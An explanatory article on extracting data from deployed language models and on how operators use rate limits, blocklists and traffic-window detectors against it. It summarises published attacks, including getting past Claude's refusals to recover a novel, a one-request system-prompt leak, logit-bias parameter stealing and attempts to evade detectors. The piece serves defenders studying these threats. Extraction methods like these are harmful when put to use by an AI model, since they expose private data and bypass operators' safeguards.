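# Rate Limits and Blocklists as Responses to Data Extraction from Large Language Models

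## What LLM data extraction is and how operators respond to it

LLM data extraction is the practice of querying a deployed large language model (LLM) to obtain data that its operator did not intend to release. The data may be text that the model memorised in training, instructions and documents available to the model while it runs, or the model's own answers, in quantities large enough to train another model. Extraction seldom requires breaking into the operator's systems, because requests can be sent through the same chat page or application programming interface (API) that customers use. An API lets customers' software send requests to the model and receive answers.

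Operators, the companies that run a model or build a service on one, can train the model to refuse requests, filter its answers or restrict what it can look up. Two other common responses act on the customer. The operator lowers the number of requests that a suspected actor may send, or it refuses all requests from that actor's accounts, network addresses or devices. Both methods are much older than language models, and operators can apply them within minutes. How much extraction they prevent, and who bears the burden, depends a good deal on the actor's goal.

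### What extraction is after

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by target: training data, prompts, and the model's abilities. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) adds the private documents that many systems now look up before they answer. The model reads both prompts and looked-up documents as text when it answers, so it is convenient to group them, leaving three targets: training data, the text the model reads when answering, and the model's abilities.

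**Training data.** Models memorise some of the text they learn from and will occasionally reproduce it. Zhao and colleagues define what an attacker can recover from a model $M$ with training set $D_{train}$ as

$$E(M) = \{\, d \in D_{train} : \mathrm{sim}(M(p), d) > \tau \text{ for some } p \in P \,\}$$

where $P$ is the set of prompts that the attacker sends, $\mathrm{sim}$ measures likeness and $\tau$ is a threshold. In words: every training item that at least one answer resembles closely enough. The definition also gives the attacker a budget, a largest number $B$ of prompts, and a rate limit is an attempt to make $B$ small.

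A limit on requests may have to be very low to prevent extraction. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers recovered 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 171 requests to continue the text, at a cost of $2.44. They recovered 95.8% of the same book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 480 such requests, at a cost of about $120, once they had got past its refusals. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter. The percentages count only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, so chance resemblance does not inflate them. However, they come from the most successful runs, with different settings for each model, and most experiments on copyrighted books recovered a tenth of the book or less.

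An operator reading the log of such a run would find a few hundred nearly identical short requests, each answered with a passage of connected prose. Anyone who read the text would quickly recognise the extraction, but a request count might not reveal it, since a customer's ordinary application can easily send 171 requests in an hour. The attempts to get past refusals are more conspicuous. For this book, Ahmed and colleagues needed 258 attempts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5,179 with GPT-4.1. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, lists a sudden spike in refusals followed by successful requests among the signs that operators should watch for.

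Data extraction can target the system prompt, the instructions an operator places before the conversation, out of the user's sight. The best-known leak, cited in OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), dates from February 2023, when the Stanford student Kevin Liu used a single request to get Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its confidential instructions, including its internal codename, "Sydney". *Just Ask* (2026) reports success on all 41 commercial models tested, but it measures success with a consistency score, and a high score does not require the original wording. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that existing attacks did worse as prompts grew longer and more structured, and worse still when the attacker could see only part of the output. In the simplest case, the operator's log contains only one odd request, so measuring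 request volume will not detect the attack.

Documents take longer to extract. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model with the question. A support assistant might draw on product manuals and, if permissions are set carelessly, on customers' emails too. Qi and colleagues ran six attacks, each over many rounds of queries, against stores that included medical questions and answers and corporate email. A filter that judged the intent of each query stopped most of those that openly asked the model to repeat its documents. It was ineffective against the one attack built from ordinary-looking questions, but the model tended to paraphrase in response to that attack and revealed substantially less.

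Here the operator may learn nothing from the wording of the requests, but the record of what the system fetched can show that one account's questions, taken together, work through the store document by document. The Cloud Security Alliance therefore lists unusual volumes of retrieval queries and answers that enumerate data among its warning signs.

Output harvesting means collecting a model's answers at scale, usually to train another model on them. This kind of training is called distillation, a standard technique that is legitimate when the operator permits it and disputed or forbidden when the operator does not. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, the actor sends $N$ prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ to a model $M$, saves the pairs $(x_i, M(x_i))$ and trains a second model $M'$ to match the saved answers as closely as possible on the same prompts.

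In February 2026 Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to make its Gemini model reveal its reasoning. The prompts covered a wide variety of tasks in languages other than English, so Google inferred that someone wanted to replicate Gemini's reasoning ability. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time, and according to Android Authority the company also blocked the associated accounts. All of these details come from Google itself. In the same month Anthropic reported harvesting campaigns spread over many accounts.

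Harvesting data from a model takes many queries, and almost any one of them could have come from a paying customer. TechInformed, summarising Google's account, describes an adversary who "uses legitimate access to probe a model at scale". A company translating its archive, or testing a model before buying, may produce much the same log.

The number of requests therefore ranges from one to a few hundred to six figures. A response triggered when volume looks abnormal suits harvesting fairly well, document extraction sometimes, and system prompt theft hardly at all.

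The types of extraction also differ in whom they harm. According to Google, harvesting does not typically put average users at risk, and the loss falls on the developers whose work is copied. Extracting memorised text or private documents can expose other people's medical histories or correspondence. An operator therefore has a better excuse for cutting off an innocent customer when it is guarding patients' records than when it is protecting its lead over a competitor.

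### Entities, rate limits and blocklists

An operator can slow down or shut out a person only by acting on something in its records that stands for that person, called an entity. An entity may be an API key (a secret string that a customer's software sends with every request), an IP address (the number that identifies a connection to the internet), an account, an organisation with many accounts, a device, or a group of accounts that the operator believes belong together.

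A rate limit caps the number of requests, or the amount of text, that the operator will handle in a given period. Operators often measure text in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. Under a per-entity rate limit, the operator counts each entity's usage separately. If the limit is 60 requests a minute for each API key, a customer who sends a 61st request within the minute gets an error message instead of an answer, and other customers are unaffected.

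A blocklist is a list of identifiers whose requests the operator refuses outright, such as accounts, keys, IP addresses or device fingerprints. A device fingerprint is a set of software, hardware and connection traits, such as browser version and screen size, that an operator uses to try to recognise a device that has not logged in.

The choice of entity depends on what the operator has recorded. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, lists useful log fields in its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). They include the identity behind each action, the text of the prompt and answer, the tokens used, the documents retrieved and a session number that links related requests. Abnormal token use can point to scraping, and the record of retrieved documents can reveal unauthorised access.

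CoSAI's list, which it presents as a selection, has no field for the network address or the device. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, tells operators to collect both. An operator without those records can act only on the account or the key. OWASP also warns that storing prompts raises privacy concerns, since users type confidential information into them.

### A limit for everyone and a limit for one

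Nearly every commercial API has a standing rate limit, which the operator sets in advance for all customers or for all customers on the same price plan. Its main purpose is to prevent any one customer from using up computing capacity that the others need. Reaching the limit does not imply misuse. A well-written program waits briefly and tries again, and a customer with a growing business asks for a higher limit.

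A rate limit imposed during an incident differs from an ordinary one, even if the same software enforces both. The operator suspects a particular entity and, because of what that entity has been sending, lowers its allowance well below that of others on the same plan. The operator bases the new limit on how fast data is leaving and how sure it is of its suspicion, rather than on capacity.

A standing limit that is somewhat too low slightly annoys many customers, whereas an incident limit on the wrong account can halt one innocent customer's product, and that customer may have no idea why.

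A standing rate limit can also alert operators to possible misuse. OWASP's guidance page *Input threats* recommends that operators log every breach of such a limit and treat it as a possible incident.

### Containment and the stages around it

Security teams divide their work on an attack into stages. OWASP and CoSAI both follow the scheme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with small differences. The first stage is preparation. The second is detection, in which the team notices something and works out what it is. Containment then stops the damage from growing, eradication removes the cause, recovery returns the service to normal, and the team reviews the incident.

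Lowering a rate limit and blocking an address are both containment measures. OWASP advises operators to throttle or temporarily disable API access for accounts with anomalous query volume. It also recommends that limits during the response account for tokens, request frequency and query type. An actor who sends few requests can still extract a lot of text with each one, and a request to export documents can expose more than a question about opening hours.

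The advice gives no threshold for "anomalous". Like every trigger based on volume, it will never catch an account that needs only one request to obtain a system prompt.

CoSAI's short-term containment measures include rate limiting, blocking users or IP addresses, adding emergency prompt filters, and isolating affected components. For systems that retrieve documents, it also lists quarantining data sources, which can protect the documents regardless of who sends the queries. CoSAI tells responders to consider how containment would affect the business and to make forensic copies before containing anything.

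Preserving evidence before containment matters more with a language model than with most software. A model generally does not give the same answer twice, even to the same input, so CoSAI asks operators to preserve the raw outputs. Without them, rerunning the suspect's prompts will not establish what the suspect obtained. Early containment can also alert the suspect, who can infer from a sudden block that somebody has noticed.

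Suppose an account is working its way through a store of customer emails by way of a support assistant:

1. In detection, an alert on retrieval volume brings the account to an analyst, who reads the session and concludes that no support query would need so many unrelated emails.
2. In containment, the team copies the logs, then cuts the account's limit or blocks it, and perhaps takes the email store offline.
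3. In eradication, engineers correct the permissions that let the assistant fetch those emails and replace any passwords or keys that the emails exposed.
4. In recovery, the store comes back under closer watch, and the team lifts or keeps the restriction according to what it found.

In this case, the third step provides the lasting protection. A throttle or a block gives the operator time to complete that step, but if the operator stops at containment, another account can still extract the emails. None of the steps can recover emails that have already been extracted.

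Harvesting leaves operators less to eradicate because the service exists to answer questions, and the actor doesn't exploit a faulty permission. An operator cannot remove this access and continue selling answers. It can strengthen its safeguards, as Google says it did, but limits and blocks tend to stay in force long after the first alert. OWASP recommends rate limits again at the end of the response process, advising teams to resume services with them and enhanced monitoring.

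Rate limits and blocklists, whether temporary or permanent, rest on the assumption that the restricted account or address belongs to the actor behind the queries. But several hundred people in an office may share a blocked address, and the person extracting data may open a new account the same afternoon. Any limit or block should therefore be judged by whether it reaches the right actor and whether that actor can return under another identity.

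## What a rate limit counts and how much it slows extraction

An operator setting a per-entity limit must choose which entity to count and how large an allowance to give it. The choice of entity comes first, because a strict limit achieves little if the actor can obtain a second allowance in a minute.

### The choice of entity

One actor can hold several entities of any kind, often with no ill intent.

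| Entity | What it identifies | How one actor comes to hold several |
|---|---|---|
| API key | A program with permission to send requests | A customer creates a key for each application or employee |
| Account | A registration, usually with an email address and a means of payment | A person registers again with another email address |
| Organisation | A paying customer, with all its accounts and keys | A company registers its subsidiaries separately |
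| Session | One conversation or one login | Every new conversation or login starts another |
| IP address | A connection to the internet | A phone uses one address at home and another on the mobile network |
| Device | A browser or machine, so far as its fingerprint is distinctive | A person owns a laptop and a phone |

OWASP recommends counting by authenticated identity (a logged-in user, API key or session token) where there is one. An operator without a reliable login can roughly identify users by IP address or device fingerprint, though several people may share either. OWASP also suggests capping all users' combined use, in case an attacker divides the work among many identities.

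A cap on total requests from all users doesn't distinguish extraction from legitimate use. It has to leave room for all legitimate demand, so on a service that answers a million requests a day, an attack of 10,000 requests adds 1% and would probably go unnoticed. If the total does reach the cap, the operator starts refusing requests from everyone.

The large model providers apply their rate limits to organisations or projects rather than to individual API keys. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, the company limits organisations and the projects that customers create within them, not individual users. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the limit applies to the organisation, and customers may set lower limits for subdivisions called workspaces. An example in Anthropic's *Rate Limits API* has a workspace limited to 1,000 requests a minute inside an organisation limited to 4,000. Google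 counts use of its Gemini API per project.

The entity a rate limit applies to can depend on where the customer bought access. Amazon Web Services (AWS) also sells access to Anthropic's Claude models, and under AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*, the starting limits apply to each workspace.

If these companies counted by key, a customer could double its allowance by creating another key, which takes seconds. Counting by organisation or project prevents this but hides individual users from the provider. If a travel company runs a chatbot for 50,000 users on someone else's model, the model provider receives all their questions as one organisation's traffic, and only the travel company can tell the users apart. Google's *Rate limits and quotas*, a guide for developers who build apps on its Firebase platform, states that a project's limit covers every application and IP address that uses the project.

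The company in the middle therefore needs limits of its own. OpenAI advises its customers to cap each end user's usage by the day, week or month, and to stop or manually review anyone who goes over. Firebase offers a setting for per-user limits. When the target is a store of private documents behind a chatbot, these limits probably matter more than the provider's, because the person extracting the documents is likely to be one of the chatbot's users.

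### Token buckets and windows

Anthropic enforces its limits with a token bucket, a common algorithm in which each request spends credits. (The "tokens" in the name are these credits and have nothing to do with tokens of text.) In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. Each entity has a bucket that holds at most $b$ credits and starts full.
2. The software adds credits at a constant rate $r$, say one a second, and discards any that would take the total above $b$.
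3. Each request costs one credit.
4. When the bucket is empty, the server refuses the request with an error, usually with a note of how long to wait.

In a period of length $t$, an entity can spend the credits it had at the start, which are at most $b$, and those that arrive during the period, which are at most $rt$. The number of requests $N$ that get through therefore satisfies

$$N(t) \le b + rt.$$

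The capacity $b$ limits how many requests a customer can send in a burst, after which the refill rate $r$ limits how fast they can continue. If an operator implemented "60 requests a minute" with $b = 60$ and $r$ at one a second, a customer who had been idle could send 120 requests in the first minute. With $b = 1$, the same customer could send 61. Anthropic warns customers that it may enforce 60 a minute as one a second, so a short burst causes errors even if the minute's total is within the limit.

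Over a day the two settings allow 86,460 and 86,401 requests, which is practically the same, so burst capacity hardly matters to someone harvesting answers for weeks. But it can matter a great deal in a short extraction. A bucket of 200 credits would have allowed, without any waiting, all 171 requests that recovered most of a Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A sliding window is the main alternative. The software counts the requests an entity has made in the last $W$ minutes and refuses the next one if the count has reached the limit $L$. This never allows more than $L$ requests in any $W$ minutes, whereas a full bucket with $b = L$ and the same average rate allows up to $2L$. An exact sliding window takes more memory because it stores the time of every recent request, while a bucket stores only the current number of credits and the time of the last update.

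Google limits spending over a rolling ten-minute window, with a cap of $10 per window on the lowest paid tier. Its daily request quota uses a fixed window that resets at midnight Pacific time, so a project can use two days' quota within a few minutes by sending requests just before and just after the reset. Over several weeks, all these designs allow about the same number of requests, so a long extraction can be estimated from the average rate, which is $r$ for a bucket and $L/W$ for a window.

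Providers have also begun to limit how quickly usage grows. Anthropic lets an organisation's usage of a model rise each minute to one step above its recent peak, and OpenAI advises customers who use more than a million input tokens a minute to increase their usage by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. These limits restrict surges, so extraction at a steady, moderate volume would not trigger them.

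### Why operators also count text

A request may contain a single word or a whole book, and longer requests take more computation. LLM providers therefore limit both requests and tokens, and customers must stay within both limits. In OpenAI's example, a customer allowed 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute can reach the request limit by sending 20 requests with only 100 tokens. OpenAI also advises customers who reach their request limit but have tokens left to combine several tasks in one request. This is ordinary efficiency, but it means that a limit on requests alone does not firmly cap how much text the model outputs.

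Anthropic counts input and output tokens separately. Output tokens are the better measure of extraction, because an actor can only take what the model outputs. The input count can understate usage, because it excludes most text that a customer sends repeatedly and the system caches. For example, a customer with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can process 10 million a minute if 80% of them come from the cache.

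The published limits are high compared with what extraction needs. Under the lowest of Anthropic's three sets of standard limits, an organisation can send up to 4,000 requests a minute to Claude Opus 5.5 and receive up to 400,000 output tokens in that time. At the usual estimate of three quarters of a word per token, that is 300,000 words a minute, or about three long novels. Some new organisations start with lower limits, partly as a precaution against fraud and abuse, and their limits rise automatically as they build up a history.

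Anthropic also accepts requests in batches of up to 100,000, for customers who can wait for the answers. The harvesting campaign that Google reported used a little over 100,000 prompts, which would have fitted into two batches. An operator watching for unusual volume should therefore count the requests inside each batch, because two batch submissions would barely change a graph of API calls per minute.

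### From the number of queries to the delay

Suppose an attack needs $Q$ queries. The bucket allows them once $b + rT \ge Q$, so the shortest possible time is $T = (Q - b)/r$. When $Q$ is much larger than $b$, this is close to

$$T = \frac{Q}{r}.$$

OWASP gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 interactions under a limit of one a minute. The attack would take about 167 hours, or seven days, which may be long enough for the operator to notice. But an attack that needs only 200 well-chosen queries would take 3 hours and 20 minutes under the same limit, so an attacker could finish it overnight.

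OWASP's estimates suggest that short attacks are common. OWASP says that extracting sensitive training data takes dozens to hundreds of crafted inputs, and that attackers can often use standard inputs already known to work. Model inversion, which tries to reconstruct training data from the pattern of a model's responses, takes thousands of queries if the attacker knows nothing about the model. OWASP gives no number for harvesting, but says the volume grows with the diversity of inputs the copy must handle.

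Slowing extraction helps only if the operator responds during the delay. If the operator takes time $D$ to notice the extraction and act, the actor can first send up to $b + rD$ queries. With a limit of one query a minute and a response time of one day, the actor can send up to 1,440 queries plus the initial burst. That is roughly a seventh of the queries in OWASP's 10,000-query attack and seven times the number needed for the 200-query attack.

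One request a minute is also far too slow for most commercial customers. Anthropic publishes a limit of 4,000 requests a minute for Claude Opus 5.5, which allows 10,000 queries in two and a half minutes. A standing limit that high leaves almost no time to detect an attack unless the attack takes millions of queries.

### How many queries published attacks needed

Two older experiments did run to millions. Both targeted models that providers have since replaced, but they show how much the calculation can vary between attacks.

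In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT by asking it to repeat one word forever. The model eventually stopped repeating the word and produced unrelated text, a small fraction of which reproduced training data word for word. To check, the researchers searched nine terabytes of public web text for exact matches of at least 50 tokens. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, including the personal details of dozens of people. They told OpenAI about the flaw on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing.

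In a separate test, the researchers sent 25 million queries to a related OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, using ordinary prompts drawn from web text. About 0.85% of the tokens the model generated belonged to passages they found verbatim in their collection.

An actor doing this kind of extraction can keep finding new material by sending more queries. ChatGPT produced over 93% of the recovered passages only once, which suggests that many more remained, and Nasr and colleagues estimated that a larger budget would yield over ten times as much. In open models, whose training data they could search directly, the amount of new material kept growing almost in proportion to the text generated, even after several hundred billion tokens, though the rate fell off sooner in some models than in others. Where the rate holds steady, halving an actor's queries roughly halves the loss, so even an imperfect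 limit helps. The loss doesn't shrink in proportion when an actor wants one particular document, because the actor either gets it or does not.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) targeted the model's parameters, the numbers that training produces. At each step, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary by multiplying an internal list of $h$ numbers by a matrix with $l$ rows, one for each token. The width $h$ is far smaller than $l$, so the scores can vary in only $h$ independent ways. Someone who collects slightly more than $h$ complete sets of scores can work out $h$ and then recover the matrix up to a linear transformation.

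The APIs of the time revealed the probabilities of only the top few tokens, but they also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. By combining the two features, the researchers could learn four scores per query, so the full matrix took about $hl/4$ queries. For OpenAI's small model ada, with a width $h$ of 1,024 and a vocabulary $l$ of about 50,000, that is about 13 million queries. Carlini and colleagues give an upper limit of 20 million queries and a cost of $4. They had OpenAI's permission, and the company confirmed the widths they found.

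An attack can thus cost very little money but still require many requests. At 60 requests a minute, 20 million queries take 231 days. The researchers measured queries separately from tokens because tokens determine the bill, while the number of queries determines how long the attack takes under a rate limit.

The table applies $T = Q/r$ to these and earlier cases. The times are the minimum that the limit alone would impose. A real attack takes longer, because the model takes time to answer and token limits may apply first.

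| Extraction | Queries | At 1 a minute | At 4,000 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, simplest case | 1 | No delay | No delay |
| Most of a novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 171 | 2 hours 51 minutes | 3 seconds |
| Harvesting campaign reported by Google | Over 100,000 | Over 69 days | Over 25 minutes |
| Width of ada (Carlini and colleagues) | Under 2 million | Under 4 years | Under 8 hours 20 minutes |
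| Final matrix of ada (Carlini and colleagues) | Under 20 million | Under 38 years | Under 3.5 days |
| Sampling gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct (Nasr and colleagues) | 25 million | 48 years | 4.3 days |

Providers also cap what a customer can spend in a month, which limits total use rather than speed. These caps would have stopped few of the published attacks. The ChatGPT attack cost $200, and both extractions of the Harry Potter novel cost less. Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows $500 a month. OpenAI's lowest paid tier allows $100, which would have interrupted the ChatGPT attack, but the allowance rises to $500 once a customer has paid $50.

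Carlini and colleagues report that after the 2024 experiment, OpenAI and Google modified their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) found that by 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude gave customers no token probabilities. Google's Gemini still returned them for the 20 most likely tokens.

A change of this kind raises $Q$ in $T = Q/r$ and leaves $r$ unchanged. Carlini and colleagues found that when an API hid probabilities but kept logit bias, their best attack needed 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25, about fifteen times as many. To get the same delay from a rate limit, an operator would have to cut every customer's allowance to a fifteenth. Hiding probabilities harms the customers who relied on them, who are presumably a small group for most services.

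Carlini and colleagues also considered an unusual rate limit, applied to each prompt. The operator would allow too few logit-bias queries on any one prompt to reveal the model's width. They saw several problems with this approach. The system would have to store every customer's queries, and to stop one actor from posing as many users, it would have to pool those queries across all users, creating considerable privacy risks.

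### Risk and the number of queries allowed

The delay formula takes $Q$ as known. But models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt may yield a memorised passage on one attempt and something else on the next. If a single query succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent queries all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

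$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

Liu and colleagues show that, if $p$ is the success rate of the best possible single query, this is also the most an actor can achieve by adapting each query to earlier answers.

If $p = 1\%$, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% with 10 queries, 18% with 20, 92% with 250 and 99.3% with 500. Cutting the limit from 20 queries to 10 therefore nearly halves the risk, but cutting it from 500 to 250 barely changes it. Lowering a limit reduces the risk roughly in proportion only if the limit keeps $np$ well below one, and operators seldom know $p$.

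To estimate it, Liu and colleagues borrow the idea of a security level from cryptography. A model has level $\beta$ for a protected collection of text if an actor needs at least $2^\beta$ queries on average to obtain any chosen passage of a given length. (The paper's symbol is $b$, used above for the bucket's capacity.) The level is $\beta = -\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the success rate for the most exposed passage. At level 10, an actor needs about 1,000 queries, which takes 17 hours at one a minute. At level 20, an actor needs about a million, which takes two years at one a minute or under four and a half hours at 4,000 a minute.

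At level 0 the first query succeeds, so no rate limit can prevent the extraction. Liu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on ten-token passages from the web, and many of the passages were close to level 0.

The level can also fall by up to $\log_2 M$ if the actor would accept any one of $M$ protected passages. With 1,024 passages, a level of 20 may fall to 10, which reduces the number of queries from about a million to about a thousand. An operator who sets a limit based on how hard it is to extract one particular customer's record could badly underestimate the risk that at least one record will be extracted.

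These estimates are deliberately pessimistic because they assume an actor who already knows the text leading up to the passage and chooses the best settings for extracting it. Real actors generally know less. The formula also requires some randomness in how the model picks tokens, since repeating a query doesn't improve the chance of extraction if the model always picks the most likely token.

Liu and colleagues also tested ways to increase the number of queries that extraction requires. They measured the share of book passages that could be extracted within $2^{32}$ queries, about four billion. Training that discouraged Llama-3.1-8B from reproducing text reduced this share from 20% to 0.4%, and revealing fewer token probabilities reduced it to 0.03%. They suggest that providers might also detect sequences of probing queries and slow or block them, but they did not test this.

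Their case for controlling access assumes that the provider can tell which person sent each query. In the formula, $n$ is the number of queries one actor sends, but a rate limit counts the queries from one entity, such as an account. With $p = 0.1\%$ and an allowance of 100 queries per account, the risk is about 10% for an actor with one account and 63% for an actor with ten.

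## Recognising extraction in the traffic of one entity

Standing rate limits high enough for commercial customers leave an operator little time to notice an extraction attack. The operator could gain time by setting a much lower limit for a single account, but it needs a reason to do so, and often the only evidence is the queries the account has sent.

### Signs of extraction

Volume is the easiest sign to measure, since the rate limiter already counts requests. OWASP suggests treating it as anomalous when one actor sends well above the normal number of requests over a set period. A growing business produces the same sign, so operators look at other features too.

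Timing is one sign, because people pause to read and they sleep. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) includes variation in the gaps between requests among the features that distinguish kinds of session, with low variation for bots and high variation for humans. Lee's data come from a simulation, so this difference is an assumption rather than a finding. Steady timing also shows only that a program is sending the requests, which is a normal way to use an API.

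Repeated templates are more informative. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that kept the same structure but varied in their details. OWASP recommends looking for such repetition across all of an actor's inputs within a period, rather than only consecutive ones, because the actor may send unrelated requests in between.

Both a narrow range of topics and unusually even coverage can be suspicious. Anthropic treats a massive volume of requests concentrated in a few areas as a mark of distillation. OWASP warns about inputs that look very uniform or cover the whole range of possible inputs. An actor who wants all of one ability, such as coding, could show both signs, because its requests would be narrow compared with everything customers ask about but unusually even within that area. Lee simulates a distiller of this kind, who works through a subject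 piece by piece until little remains uncovered. Ordinary customers' requests are less even, since they tend to ask a few things very often and many things once.

Requests for written-out reasoning are the sign of extraction most specific to language models. The working behind a mathematics answer can teach another model how to solve similar problems, even when the answer itself is a single number. In a campaign that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese company DeepSeek, prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which produces scores that a developer can use in training. Anthropic says it has built classifiers that detect requests for reasoning, but it gives no error rates for them.

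### Why a single query reveals so little

Anthropic gives an example prompt similar to those it saw in distillation campaigns. The prompt tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and provide insights based on real data, with complete reasoning. Many ordinary customers could send the same prompt. Anthropic considers it a sign of distillation only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from many coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

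Lee calls a single transaction "almost information-free". In Lee's example, the sender of a prompt that sets off a safety filter may be a curious researcher, may have made a typing error, or may be starting an attack. Lee therefore classifies whole sessions. An account's entire history would be too long a unit to classify, because years of normal use could hide the start of an attack.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) found in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* that individual queries reveal little about whether extraction is taking place. They tested two existing anomaly detectors, which rate one text at a time, on queries from published extraction attacks. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rate a random extraction query as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing would score 50%. DATE scored 49.5%, and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance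 (how far a query lies from the centre of normal traffic, allowing for that traffic's usual spread) scored 70.1%. Both had done much better in earlier work on finding unusual texts, but extraction queries often aren't unusual, because attackers take them from natural sources such as encyclopaedia articles and reading-comprehension questions.

### Comparing a window with past traffic

Liu, Guo and Dong's detector instead assesses queries together in batches called traffic windows. A window may hold the queries of one account, a group of accounts or the whole service. The operator needs a collection of past queries it trusts to be benign, but no examples of attacks.

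The detector first embeds every query, which means converting it into a list of numbers. It does this with a sentence encoder, a small language model trained to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. The numbers are coordinates in a space with many dimensions, where two questions about heart medicine lie close together even if they share few words.

The detector then measures the similarity of two points $x$ and $y$ with a function called a kernel:

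$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This equals 1 for identical points and approaches 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how quickly it falls. Liu, Guo and Dong take a base value from the typical distance between benign queries and average the results for half, one, two and four times that value, so the detector does not depend on a single bandwidth.

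The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two batches, $X$ and $Y$, by their average similarities. Its square is estimated as

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(X,Y) = \bar{k}_{XX} + \bar{k}_{YY} - 2\,\bar{k}_{XY},$$

where $\bar{k}_{XX}$ is the average similarity between different queries within $X$, $\bar{k}_{YY}$ is the same for $Y$, and $\bar{k}_{XY}$ is the average similarity between a query in $X$ and a query in $Y$.

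Suppose, for illustration, that benign queries have an average similarity of 0.30 to one another, whether they come from the same batch or different ones. The result for two benign batches is then $0.30 + 0.30 - 0.60 = 0$. Now suppose a window contains many variations of one template, with an average similarity of 0.50 to one another and 0.25 to benign queries. The result is then $0.30 + 0.50 - 0.50 = 0.30$. A window can also score above zero when its queries are unusually varied, because the statistic responds to any difference between the two distributions.

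The score must exceed a threshold, which the operator sets from benign traffic alone:

1. The software draws 1,000 pairs of random batches from the benign collection and calculates the squared MMD of each pair. The results show how much normal traffic differs from itself by chance.
2. It sets the threshold $\tau$ at the 95th percentile of those results.
3. For a new window $T$, it draws 20 benign batches of the same size and averages the 20 results to get a score $s(T)$.
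4. It flags the window if $s(T) > \tau$.

The detector flagged 0.3% of benign windows, fewer than the 5% one might expect from a 95th percentile threshold. The averaging in the third step probably explains the difference, because an average of 20 comparisons between benign batches is seldom high by chance, while a single comparison can be. When Liu, Guo and Dong used one comparison instead of 20, the false positive rate rose to 5.3%.

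### What the detector caught

The test used fourteen pairs of attack queries and normal queries. The attack queries came from four published extraction methods and consisted of medical questions, reading-comprehension questions in a template, and text based on Wikipedia. The normal queries came from eight public datasets, including film reviews, news and chatbot conversations. For each pair, the researchers tested 50 windows of only normal queries, 50 of only attack queries and 50 at each of several mixtures, with 1,500 queries per window. They then repeated everything with three random seeds.

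The detector flagged every window in which attack queries made up 25%, 50% or 100% of the total. It flagged 93.7% of windows with a 10% attack share and 59.0% of those with a 5% share.

Detection drops so steeply because, when a share $\rho$ of the window comes from an attack and the rest is ordinary, the expected squared MMD is about $\rho^2$ times that of a pure attack. At a 10% share the score is about a hundredth of its full value, and at 5% it is about a four-hundredth, which chance differences between benign batches can easily hide.

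The 59.0% is also an average of very different results. With the templated reading-comprehension questions, the detector flagged every window at a 5% share. For two of the pairs that used Wikipedia text, where the attack queries resembled the normal ones, it flagged only 4% of windows.

An operator monitoring a single entity can also see windows that mix extraction queries with ordinary ones, for example when one user of a customer's chatbot is harvesting answers. If extraction queries make up 5% of a window of 1,500, there are 75 of them.

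Larger windows improve detection because chance differences between benign batches shrink roughly in proportion to window size. The researchers varied the size from 100 to 1,500 queries on five of the fourteen pairs. Detection rose from 1.2% to 74.4% when attack queries made up 5% of a window, and from 4.8% to 93.6% when they made up 10%, while false positives stayed at or below 1.2%. Windows containing only attack queries were detected close to 100% of the time at every size.

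An operator may need only about 100 queries to notice an account that does nothing except extract data, but it needs many more when the traffic is mixed. An account sending 60 requests a minute fills a window of 1,500 in 25 minutes, while one sending 100 a day takes 15 days. The 171 requests that recovered most of a novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro would not fill such a window. Zhao and colleagues warn that as attacks need fewer queries, they become harder to detect before they finish.

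Attackers may also choose their queries to avoid detection. Liu, Guo and Dong tested two such attempts in one setting, copying a model that judges whether film reviews are positive. Detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 70% in one attempt and to 78% in the other, but stayed at 100% for shares of 10% or more. The copied models' accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to about 67%. In this case evasion hurt the attacker more than it helped, but the researchers say stronger attackers could do better.

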